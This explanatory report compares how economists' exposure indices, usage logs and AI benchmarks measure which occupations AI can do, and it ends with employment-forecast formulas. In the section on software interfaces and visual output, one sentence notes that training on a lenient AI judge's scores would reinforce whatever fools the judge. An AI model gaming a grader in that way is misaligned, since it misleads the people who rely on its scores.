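In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label about 200,000 Copilot conversations by O\*NET's broader work activities. Each conversation got one set of labels for what the user was trying to do and another for what the AI did. If a claims clerk asks how to word a refusal, the user's activity is corresponding with a customer, while the AI's is closer to advising.

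For each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues then measured three things: whether it comes up often enough to count, how often the AI completes what the user wanted, and how much of the activity the AI's help covers. On either side of the conversation, the score of occupation $o$ is

$$A_o = \sum_j w_{oj}\, \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge f^*]\; c_j\, s_j$$

where $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of use, $f^*$ the minimum share, $c_j$ the completion rate, $s_j$ the measure of scope, and $w_{oj}$ the activity's weight in the occupation. The final applicability score averages the user's side and the AI's side.

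This method doesn't filter activities through an older rubric, so an activity that everyone expected AI to be unable to do can still score. But it gives less detail about individual jobs. Because occupations share activities, a job can get credit for conversations that people in quite different jobs had. For example, a casino cage worker and an online merchant both execute financial transactions, so they would get the same completion rate for that activity.

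### How often Claude succeeds, in Claude's judgment

Adoption doesn't measure how well AI did the work. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) estimated success rates from a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. They asked Claude to judge from each transcript whether it had completed the task. To check these verdicts, they compared them with a human researcher's on a small set of chats with user feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They describe the measures as directionally accurate and warn against treating any of them as exact.

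That is a weaker standard than the Remote Labor Index's comparisons with professional work, where an AI judge passed far more of the newer models' deliverables than people did. A transcript may also end before anyone notices a mistake. The rates are more useful for comparing kinds of work than for estimating how often an employer would accept the result.

| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |
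| Share in which the user mostly hands the task over | 45% | about 75% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Claude also estimated the times in the table. In API use, the success rate falls from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. In chat it falls much more slowly, and the 19-hour figure is extrapolated from the fitted line. METR's horizon for Sonnet 4.5, a leading Claude model of the time, was about 2 hours.

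Appel and colleagues suggest that chat does better on long tasks because the user breaks the work into steps and corrects the model along the way. That fits the earlier calculation in which a person checks an agent's work every 25 steps. But each record behind the API figure contains a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so a company's automated process might succeed even though Claude marks one of its exchanges as a failure.

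Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate overstates what it could do on all the work in a job. A better model might not raise the rate either, because users would give it harder work. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. The 19 hours and METR's 2 hours therefore don't contradict each other, since the first describes what people get done with Claude's help and the second describes what a model can do alone on a fixed set of tasks.

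### Complexity, experience and delegation

Appel and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's request. In chat, success is about 70% for requests below high school level and 66% for college-level ones. Claude estimates that people finish high school-level requests about 9 times as fast with its help, and college-level requests about 12 times as fast. Success varies more with subject matter than with schooling. Claude judged that it succeeded on 78% of requests about managing everyday life, but only 61% of those about developing and debugging software.

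In a March report on "learning curves", Anthropic (2026) found that Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap shrinks to about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and is about 4 points after further controls for model, country and type of use. Experienced users went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less. They may have learned how to work with it, but people who got poor results have probably stopped using it and so dropped out of the data.

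Programming allows a stricter test of success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counts a session as successful only if there is evidence such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject. On coding tasks, people from every major occupational group did nearly as well on average as software engineers. People made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, so these success rates can't show how well the agent would do if it also had to make the plan.

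How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the task. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how many decisions users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and found the average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when making the same kind of thing. The median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. The report gives no new success rates that would show whether the single prompt works as well.

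Observed exposure gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to AI, so an occupation's score can rise because Anthropic released a product that encourages delegation, even if the model is no better at the work. The March report describes a similar effect on counts. Claude Code splits a piece of programming into many small API requests, and Anthropic's software labels them as separate tasks.

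### Success weighted by working time

Appel and colleagues used the success rates to build another occupational score, effective AI coverage. It estimates the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

$$C_o = \sum_i w_{oi}\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is Claude's success rate on task $i$, and $w_{oi}$ is the task's share of working time in the occupation, adjusted for how often the task comes up. Tasks that don't appear in the logs add nothing.

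Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but their effective coverage is among the highest because one of those tasks, reading documents and entering the data, takes most of their time and Claude usually succeeds at it. Radiologists also rank higher by effective coverage than by share of tasks covered, because interpreting images and writing reports fill much of their day. Microbiologists rank lower because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

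The score for radiologists depends heavily on how conversations are matched to jobs. A person who asks Claude about a scan may be a patient, and the score doesn't measure whether radiologists have given up any work. Appel and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a conversation that their software matches to a teacher giving a lecture.

### What people configure agents to do

A user may try something once in a chat and never repeat it, but writing instructions for an agent takes more commitment. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, therefore studied the "skill" files in which people publish such instructions. They started with 3.8 million files from GitHub and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, files in other languages, and files that were unusable or unrelated to work. They turned each file's description and each O\*NET task into a vector, a list of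 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how similar the vectors were. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

Computer programmers rank first, followed by software testers and management analysts. Technical writers and database administrators are also in the top 20. Oral surgeons, podiatrists and tapers (who seal the joints between sheets of drywall) have the lowest scores, and roofers and bartenders score almost as low. The table compares this ranking with older measures.

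| Compared with | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Overlap between the high groups | 0.33 |
| RL Feasibility Index | Rank correlation | 0.56 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit for E2 | Rank correlation | 0.47 |
| Observed exposure | Rank correlation | 0.26 |

The overlap of 0.33 is the number of occupations in both high groups divided by the number in at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the occupations now delegating to agents differ sharply from those that Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over. Two unrelated lists that each contain half of all occupations would overlap by one third, so the 2013 probabilities barely predict a job's place in the new ranking. Tire builders and technical writers were both at high risk in 2013, but tire builders now rank near the bottom and technical writers near the top.

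Lee and colleagues explain the closer match with the RL index by the effort that a skill file takes, which people will make only where the technology works reliably. That may be true, but their averaging gives a reason for caution. Since all the vectors have length one, the average similarity of task $t$ to the files is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} V_t \cdot V_s = V_t \cdot \bar{V}$$

where $N$ is the number of files and $\bar{V}$ is the average of their vectors. The index therefore compares every task with one "average file". Suppose that 1% of the files match a task almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9, and the rest have a similarity of 0.05. The task scores 0.0585. A task with a similarity of 0.1 to every file scores 0.1, although nobody has written an agent for it. Counting the close matches would come nearer to measuring delegation.

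Industrial production managers, who run factories, score slightly higher than web developers, probably because their O\*NET tasks use the language of coordinating, reviewing and reporting that fills many skill files. It is very unlikely that they delegate more to agents on a website for programmers. The index is good evidence that the files resemble office work rather than roofing, but weak evidence about how office jobs rank against each other. Lee and colleagues found similar results for about 53,000 skills from another marketplace, but they used the same averaging.

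They also found that among jobs requiring at least a master's degree, the index falls as pay rises. They suggest that the best-paid professionals either can't write down what they know or choose not to. The 20 lowest-scoring occupations include five kinds of doctor or dentist, whose work is partly manual, and this may explain some of the pattern more simply.

### Whose work the logs leave out

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but account for 32% of Claude's consumer conversations and 52% of its enterprise use, according to Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut argue that scores built from logs mix two things, how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks and how many people in that occupation use the platform. They define an occupation's representation as

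$$\psi_o = \frac{\text{share of conversations}}{\text{share of employment}}$$

which is about 9 for computer occupations and 0.08 for food preparation. More conversations from the same customers don't help, because the extra data come from the same skewed group.

Yin and Ogut built versions of the exposure score from different sets of logs and used each in the same analysis of employment. Switching from Claude's consumer conversations to its enterprise use reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Using a later release of the consumer data nearly doubled the estimated loss, from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. They then divided each occupation's score by its representation among the platform's users, to approximate the score if those users matched the workforce. This reduced the link with official job projections from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per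 standard deviation.

Dividing by representation may overcorrect Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. Yin and Ogut's version multiplies the rubric score by an occupation's share of conversations, so ten times the share gives ten times the score. In the original, a task with 100 uses and one with a million pass the same threshold, so overrepresentation can help programmers' tasks pass but can't inflate their scores without limit. Dividing by representation also magnifies errors for groups that rarely appear, more than twelvefold for food preparation workers, and it doesn't correct for which tasks people bring to the platform.

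Researchers use Claude disproportionately for data analysis. It accounts for 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, but Anthropic estimates that it takes 27.6% of their time. The scientists in the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. The logs can't show whether Claude is bad at these activities or whether scientists prefer to do them themselves.

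Surveys can fill some of the gap. For its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure for their occupations. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey reached heavier users and because few people do every task on their occupation's list. The respondents also do not represent workers as a whole, since roughly 30% have computer or mathematical jobs.

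Logs are least informative about work that is already automated. An insurer might use another company's model to build a system that writes all its claim letters, and then stop hiring clerks. Claude's logs would contain none of those letters. The remaining clerks might use Claude only for difficult cases, so the logs would show people and AI working together even though the occupation was shrinking.

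## Where the two lists of hard features agree and differ

Economists and evaluators largely agree about features economists have added to their lists since 2018, such as feedback and long chains of decisions. They disagree about originality and persuasion, which Frey and Osborne expected to protect jobs for a decade or two. The two groups can't be compared yet on physical work, care and responsibility, because evaluators have hardly tested any of these.

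The table covers nine features. In it, "ML suitability" is the 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, and "RL index" is the RL Feasibility Index of Tomei and Klein Teeselink.

| Feature | Indices that score it | What tests of AI show now | Do the lists agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical manipulation | Most, often by definition | Impressive robot demonstrations; few benchmarks | Cannot compare |
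| Originality | Frey and Osborne | AI proves famous open theorems but fails most paid design projects | Conflict where a program can check the result |
| Social intelligence and persuasion | Frey and Osborne; Arntz and colleagues | AI out-persuades professionals; nobody has tested care | Conflict on persuasion; cannot compare on care |
| Routineness | Autor and colleagues | AI does best on familiar work, including programming | Partly agree |
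| Verifiability and feedback | ML suitability; RL index | Agents do worse when people grade the whole result | Agree |
| Length and depth of steps | ML suitability; RL index (depth only) | Length matters in software, hardly at all on freelance projects | Agree on depth; conflict on hours |
| Missing context | ML suitability; RL index | Scores drop when the instructions leave things out | Agree, on thin evidence |
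| Software interfaces and visual output | RL index | A main source of failure on freelance projects | Conflict |
| Cost of error and responsibility | ML suitability; some newer indices | Almost no tests | Cannot compare |

Comparing whole scores would hide most of this, because researchers can agree closely about what a job consists of and still rank it very differently. The overall exposure score in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a newer index, has a correlation of only 0.05 with Webb's patent score for robots. But the share of an occupation's work that the Atlas researchers count as physical correlates with Webb's score at 0.72. Eloundou and colleagues' scores, calculated with full credit for software that hasn't been built yet, similarly have a correlation of 0.22 with the Atlas's overall score and 0.78 with its share of work that suits systems like language models.

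### Physical manipulation

In several indices, hands-on work counts as safe from automation by definition. The RL index gives zero to any task that needs a body, and Eloundou and colleagues' rubric excludes robots, so neither score is evidence of what robots can do.

Frey and Osborne did make an argument about robots, which in 2013 had trouble finding objects in clutter, gripping irregular shapes and recovering from a drop. Broady and colleagues review the changes since then. Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute now run the humanoid robot Atlas with a single model that takes in camera images, the robot's sense of its own position, and language. Atlas can walk, grasp things, rebalance when it reaches and recover after dropping an object, without separate training for each task. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to play badminton through reinforcement learning, adjusting to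 each new path of the shuttlecock. Cameras that measure depth also let robots pick up items in changing surroundings with less setup.

Broady and colleagues conclude that such advances have "narrowed or eliminated" many of the 2013 limits. Their evidence supports only "narrowed", because their examples are mostly demonstrations and the review gives no working speeds, costs or success rates on a fixed set of tasks. Those numbers matter for jobs. For example, a robot that gripped plates correctly 99% of the time would still drop ten in every thousand, which few restaurants would accept.

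### Originality

Frey and Osborne illustrated the creative bottleneck with jokes and theories, but both are now weak examples. In a 2024 experiment that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as human-written ones.

The evidence on theories is much stronger. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But in the same month, three computer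 scientists posted a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026).

Paid design work seems to show the opposite. In July 2026 the best agent passed only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In one project, the client supplied a voiceover for a tree-care company's advertisement and wanted about 60 seconds of animation to go with it. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better, but it still would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work.

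These failures are weak evidence about originality, though, because agents also have trouble with dimensioned floor plans, which require no new idea. Agents fail mostly at execution and at noticing their own faults. The proofs and the design projects differ most in how the results are checked. Lean can reject a bad proof immediately, as many times as necessary, while a person has to look at an advertisement to see that it is clumsy.

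Originality therefore no longer makes work hard for AI when a program can check the result. It may still do so when people have to judge the work's value, as in choosing a research direction, but the evidence for that comes from only a handful of METR's tasks.

### Persuasion, negotiation and care

Frey and Osborne represented social intelligence by four O\*NET ratings: persuasion, negotiation, social perceptiveness, and assisting and caring for others. Tests of AI now support different conclusions about these four skills and activities.

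Persuasion is the clearest case. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result deserves more weight because people give up money when they donate but nothing when they agree with an argument. Using persuasion as a bottleneck now would mean scoring jobs by a skill at which AI beats specialists.

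On social perceptiveness, Broady and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems detect and respond to emotional cues about as well as people do, and sometimes better. This evidence doesn't show that patients or customers would accept a machine in place of a person, and none of it tests caring for a frail person or negotiating with someone who can walk away.

An index that combines these four skills can't show that one of them has stopped protecting jobs. Eloundou and colleagues' scores do separate the occupations, with GPT-4 rating telemarketers 0.79, childcare workers 0.16 and home health aides 0.07, according to Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Much of that gap reflects physical work, because home health aides have to lift and wash people as well as talk to them.

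Talking therapies are a better test because they involve care but little lifting. Marriage and family therapists score only 0.13 on Eloundou and colleagues' measure, but they and other counselors score slightly above the median on the RL index. This is surprising because the RL rubric uses psychotherapy as its example of work whose outcomes experts dispute. The physical gate probably explains this. The median occupation has many tasks that score zero because they require a body, so counselors can still score above the median if their tasks are digital but hard to grade.

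### Routine work and familiar work

Autor and colleagues called a task routine if people could write down the rules for doing it. Evaluators have a related idea, that AI does best on tasks it can solve with methods it learned in training. The analysis of METR's tasks gave this idea only slight support.

Bookkeeping fits both descriptions. Programming fits only the evaluators', because nobody can state rules for writing good software, but the internet is full of examples of it. The reverse also happens. An insurer may have a simple set of approval codes that appears nowhere outside its own manual, so the work is routine for the clerk and unfamiliar to the model. (Giving the model the manual may solve this, which makes it a problem of context.)

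The RL index comes closest to scoring routineness directly, because it rates how much a task varies from case to case. Digital tasks have a lower average rating on this scale than on the index's other scales, so routine tasks may make up less of office work than the older theory suggests.

### Verifiability and feedback

Economists and evaluators agree most clearly that work is harder for AI when feedback is unclear or results are hard to verify. Tasks with unclear feedback score lower on the ML suitability index. In the RL index, feedback and verification have the two largest weights in the factor that the eight ratings share. Evaluators report that agents do much worse when people judge a whole piece of software than when a program runs tests on it. The mathematical proofs also fit this pattern.

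The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tomei and Klein Teeselink developed their rubric with reinforcement learning experts. Those experts and the evaluators both know how companies train models, so the two lists partly reflect the same opinion. Employment data or records of which tasks companies automate would be an independent check.

Eloundou and colleagues' rubric includes verifiability only by implication, since raters judged whether the result would be equally good, which assumes that someone can tell. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of how people use these scores, describes them as measuring time saved on discrete tasks with verifiable outputs. The lack of an explicit verifiability criterion may be why chief executives score 0.45, close to actuaries at 0.50, though there is no agreed way to grade a corporate strategy.

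### Length, depth and missing context

No older index measures how long a task takes, and O\*NET's task statements don't include it. ML suitability and the RL index score a related feature, the number of decisions that depend on earlier ones. That number is probably a better measure of difficulty for AI than time, since the hours a task takes a human predict AI success on METR's software tasks but hardly at all on freelance projects.

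Still, the depth ratings are not strong evidence. A language model assigned them after reading a single sentence about each task, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't compare them with the number of steps agents actually take.

Missing context matters to both groups, and *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can change an exposure score. In the study, a language model played a worker, split a task into steps, and estimated how long each step takes and how much of that time a chatbot would save. For a restaurant host taking and recording reservations, a rubric based on a single overall judgment put the time saved at 80% to 100%. The step-by-step method put it at no more than 25%, because a chatbot can do little with the restaurant's waiting list if it isn't connected to it.

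The step-by-step method rates at least half the tasks as moderately or highly exposed in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Apart from limits inherent to a chatbot, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems. Wan and colleagues point out that a rubric with a fixed list of capabilities can't distinguish a physically impossible task from one that is merely blocked by privacy or a closed system. But their worker is also simulated, and nobody timed a real host, so the result shows more about how sensitive the scores are to context than about the true savings.

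Benchmarks offer only a little direct evidence on how AI handles missing information, because most tests of paid work supply everything in the brief, as Brand and Burnham complain. Patwardhan and colleagues provide some with their shortened GDPval prompts. Both groups recognize the problem of the incomplete claim file in the earlier example, but neither has measured it well.

### Software interfaces and visual output

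The RL index treats software access as a small obstacle, and tool access and tangible output have the highest average ratings of its eight dimensions. The Remote Labor Index suggests that both are harder than the RL index rates them, because operating professional software is one of agents' weakest skills.

The RL rubric rates a task highly if it has tangible output, meaning a product that someone can inspect without watching the work. A 3D model of a bathroom meets that condition, but the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried was far too lenient with such work. If a developer used that judge's scores as rewards, training would reinforce whatever fools the judge. The RL index probably overrates visual work, at least until AI judges improve, because its rubric gives credit for expected progress in AI judging.

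### Cost of error and responsibility

Economists score responsibility in several ways. A task scores lower on ML suitability if errors are intolerable or if someone must explain the decision. The rubric that Wan and colleagues used for comparison has one class for tasks that AI could do almost entirely but that need a person because of liability, trust or rare disasters, and another for tasks whose results nobody has to check or answer for.

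*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* lowers an occupation's score for interpersonal, regulatory and physical barriers. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.84 with Felten and colleagues' AIOE and a lower correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores. The paper attributes the lower correlation to its deductions for barriers, but this is doubtful because AIOE makes no such deductions either and correlates more strongly. The deductions may not change the ranking much.

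*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) approaches responsibility differently, by separating execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is judging whether it is right. On this view, a claims supervisor who approves letters does work that remains even when AI writes every letter. Gan scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements on this distinction. In a random sample of 200 tasks, the execution scores correlated at 0.81 with the average rating of four people who had not seen the scores, although the four often disagreed with each other. The score adds only modest predictive power beyond the evaluation activities O\*NET already lists.

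Evaluators can measure how often AI makes a serious mistake. GDPval's graders, for example, judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic. But evaluators can't measure who would be responsible for a mistake, because that depends on laws and contracts. Even if an agent matched a pharmacist's error rate, the law might still require a pharmacist's signature.

### What each side leaves out

Frey and Osborne, Felten and colleagues, and Webb did not score task length, missing context or verifiability, which were difficult to score from their source material. O\*NET records what a worker needs, such as originality or a steady hand, but has almost no information on whether the necessary files are complete or how quickly mistakes are noticed. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock avoided this problem in 2018 by writing their own questions.

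Benchmarks are narrow in a different way. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to O\*NET occupations and finds that the tests center on programming. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of that study, mathematics and coding get 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of American jobs.

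*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks by O\*NET's 41 general work activities. The benchmarks cover 24 of the activities and miss the other 17, which are all physical or managerial.

Even an activity that counts as covered can have almost no benchmarks that test the work itself. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, including a translation test and several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge. HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, is more relevant, but none of the 21 has an AI look after anyone. "Developing objectives and strategies" has two, one of which is the bar exam. Any claim that benchmarks cover a kind of work should therefore be checked against what the AI has to do in them.

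### Three occupations under every measure

Proofreaders, graphic designers and power plant operators show how these disagreements affect particular jobs. In the table, "exposure score" is Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 rating with half credit for tasks that need extra software.

| | Proofreaders | Graphic designers | Power plant operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
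| Exposure score | 0.955 | 0.500 | 0.233 |
| RL index | 75.5 | Between 44 and 54 | Above the median of 28.9 |
| Nearest benchmark | GDPval's tasks for editors | Remote Labor Index: 15.8% across all projects | None |

**Proofreaders** score high on every measure. Their exposure score is 0.955 across 11 tasks, which means a chatbot alone could halve the time on ten of them and a chatbot with added software could do so on the eleventh. On the RL index they rank second of 894 occupations. Their work has little to do with the 2013 bottlenecks, and a program can easily score it by planting errors in a text and counting how many the AI finds. Tasks that depend on context remain hard, such as judging whether an odd sentence is a mistake or intentional.

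No published benchmark tests proofreading as an occupation, possibly because evaluators have little reason to test work that AI does easily. The Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing for that reason. Benchmarks may therefore lack tests for the occupations on which the exposure indices agree most.

**Graphic designers** had an 8% probability of automation in a 2013 estimate, when originality and artistic skill seemed to protect them. Their exposure score of 0.500 is moderate only because tasks that need added software get half credit. All 16 of their tasks must be of this kind, since GPT-4 rated none as ones a chatbot alone could speed up by half. The score would be 0 if such tasks got no credit and 1 if they got full credit. More than 60 occupations, including architects, arbitrators and hotel desk clerks, score exactly 0.500, so the score can't rank them against each other.

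The Remote Labor Index is closer to what designers do, but its 15.8% rate also covers video, architecture and games, and the rate for graphic design alone could be quite different. Agents have managed some logos but not the engagement ring. Designers looked safe in 2013 for a reason that has since weakened. Agents still struggle with design work because they have trouble operating the software and seeing what is wrong with a picture, two difficulties that Frey and Osborne did not score.

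Power plant operators get the most contradictory scores. Frey and Osborne give them an 85% probability of computerisation. Autor and colleagues would probably have agreed, since they counted this kind of monitoring as routine. Eloundou and colleagues give them 0.233, below the median of 0.36. At that score, at least 16 of the operators' 30 tasks get no credit. But the RL index puts them in the upper half.

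These scores measure different things, so each could be correct. A writing tool saves a turbine operator little time, but a trained control system might run the turbines. Wan and colleagues count real-time monitoring as an obstacle to time savings because they consider chatbots, while Tomei and Klein Teeselink count it as an advantage because they consider agents being trained.

No benchmark can show whether operators' work resists AI, because the only public one listed under "controlling machines and processes" is RoboSpatialHome, which tests spatial understanding in homes. The low exposure score is a poor reason to think operators are safe from automation, and the two higher scores don't account for the consequences of a wrong decision.

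### Comparing success with exposure

No published study appears to have compared agents' success rates on an occupation's tasks with that occupation's exposure score. Putka and colleagues sort the studies they review by whether researchers define AI by its capabilities or by records of its use, with no separate category for measured success on a job's own tasks.

Mouchel and colleagues come fairly close to comparing exposure indices with agent benchmarks. Across 756 occupations, different versions of their scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with Anthropic's observed exposure, and Eloundou and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.64. But observed exposure measures what people use Claude for, not whether Claude succeeds. Part of the agreement is also built in, because observed exposure uses a filter based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

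Wan and colleagues have both exposure measures and benchmark scores, but could not easily compare them. They built cheap benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's occupations, and the scores correlate with GDPval's at 0.67 on average. However, a language model grades each answer by comparing it with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The scores can therefore show which model is better at accountants' work, but not whether that work is harder for AI than nurses' work, which a comparison with exposure requires. The synthetic questions also come from simulated workers describing how AI could save them time, so the tasks are not a fair sample of the job.

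Exposure scores and AI success rates can be roughly compared across broad job groups. Mertens and colleagues measured success rates on text tasks of 49.8% for legal work, 63.9% for office support and 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports average exposure scores of 0.49, 0.60 and 0.13 for the same groups. The least exposed group had the highest success rate. Three groups can't establish a pattern, and the repair tasks included only those that consist of text. Still, the figures suggest that exposure may depend mostly on how many of a job's tasks AI can attempt, and much less on how well it does them.

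Evaluators could run a proper study with existing methods. They would draw tasks at random from each occupation's O\*NET list, since hand-picked tasks tend to suit AI. People who do the job would build several real cases for each task, leaving the files as incomplete as they usually are. Agents would attempt each case several times, working alone. Other workers in the same occupation would judge whether an employer would accept the result, without knowing who produced it. Physical tasks would need a separate analysis, because they can make two measures agree by themselves, as they do with the RL index and Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

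With the results, researchers could estimate

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + b\,s_i + c\,\ln t_i + d\,v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, $s_i$ its exposure score, $t_i$ the time it takes a person and $v_i$ a rating of how easily someone can check the result. If $b$ is clearly positive, exposure scores contain information about unaided work that length and verifiability don't capture. If $b$ is near zero, people who read exposure scores as automation scores are reading something into them that isn't there.

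The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true success rates average 50% and vary between occupations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With $n$ tasks per occupation, the share of the measured variation that is real is

$$R = \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.25/n}$$

and the correlation the researchers observe is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so $R$ is about 0.17, and a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.24. With 44 occupations, anything below about 0.30 could easily be chance. With GDPval's full set of 30 tasks per occupation, the observed correlation would be about 0.44, which is enough to detect. But GDPval includes only occupations that work mostly on computers, whose exposure scores are relatively close together, and this would lower the correlation again.

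## What each approach implies for forecasts of displacement

To turn an exposure or benchmark score into a number of jobs, a forecaster has to estimate how much labor AI removes from each unit of output, whether employers will adopt it at its price, whether the tasks AI doesn't speed up become a bottleneck, and how much more customers will buy once the product is cheaper. Forecasters who start from the same scores can predict job growth or decline, depending on these estimates.

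### From labor saved to jobs

Suppose AI removes a share $s$ of the labor that each unit of output requires. Suppose also that running the AI costs next to nothing and that competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls to $1-s$ of its old level. If $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds to price (the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut), sales grow by a factor of $(1-s)^{-\varepsilon}$. Each unit sold needs only $1-s$ as much labor as before, so employment changes by

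$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1-s)\,(1-s)^{-\varepsilon} = (1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $s = 0.2$, employment falls by about 11% in an industry where $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and rises by about 12% in one where $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. For claims clerks $\varepsilon$ is probably near zero, since making letters cheaper doesn't increase the number of car accidents, and employment would fall by nearly 20%.

The formula follows from a model that Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used to explain the history of American manufacturing. Labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Later, productivity growth began to reduce employment. Broadwoven textile mills had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though part of that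 decline was due to trade. Bessen's explanation is that a first set of clothes is worth buying at almost any price, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Once cloth is cheap enough for most of its uses, cutting the price further increases sales only a little. So $\varepsilon$ tends to fall as a product gets cheaper, and an estimate from before AI may be too high afterwards.

The 12% employment gain depends on AI being free. If running it costs half as much as the labor it saves, a 20% labor saving lowers the price by only 10%. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, employment is then multiplied by $0.8 \times 0.9^{-1.5}$, or about 0.94, which is a 6% loss. Keeping employment level would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.1. The result is the same if AI is free but wages are only half of the firm's costs.

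The formula also breaks down for very large savings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses the remark in a 2026 essay (*The Last Ten Per Cent*). Keeping everyone employed on the last tenth would require customers to buy ten times as much. An $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 implies that they would buy about 32 times as much, which few people would find plausible for legal advice. If AI does all of the work, employment is zero regardless of demand.

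Few occupations have a measured $\varepsilon$. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) instead asked GPT-5.4 how much more people would buy of each occupation's output if its price fell by 10%. The model rated demand for the work of graphic designers and software developers among the most responsive, and demand for firefighters' work among the least. Richmond calls the answers largely consistent with published estimates, but the answers for teachers were between 0.3 and 0.45, while the study of Wisconsin teachers cited for comparison found 0.72. With $s = 0.2$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 implies 14% fewer teaching jobs, and 0.72 implies 6% fewer.

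### How much labor AI saves

Economists and evaluators can both estimate $s$, the share of work time that AI saves, but only by making assumptions. If AI halved the time for the 94% of computer and mathematical work that Eloundou and colleagues' rubric rates as exposed, $s$ would be 0.47. If it halved the time for only the 33% that Claude's logs cover, $s$ would be about 0.17.

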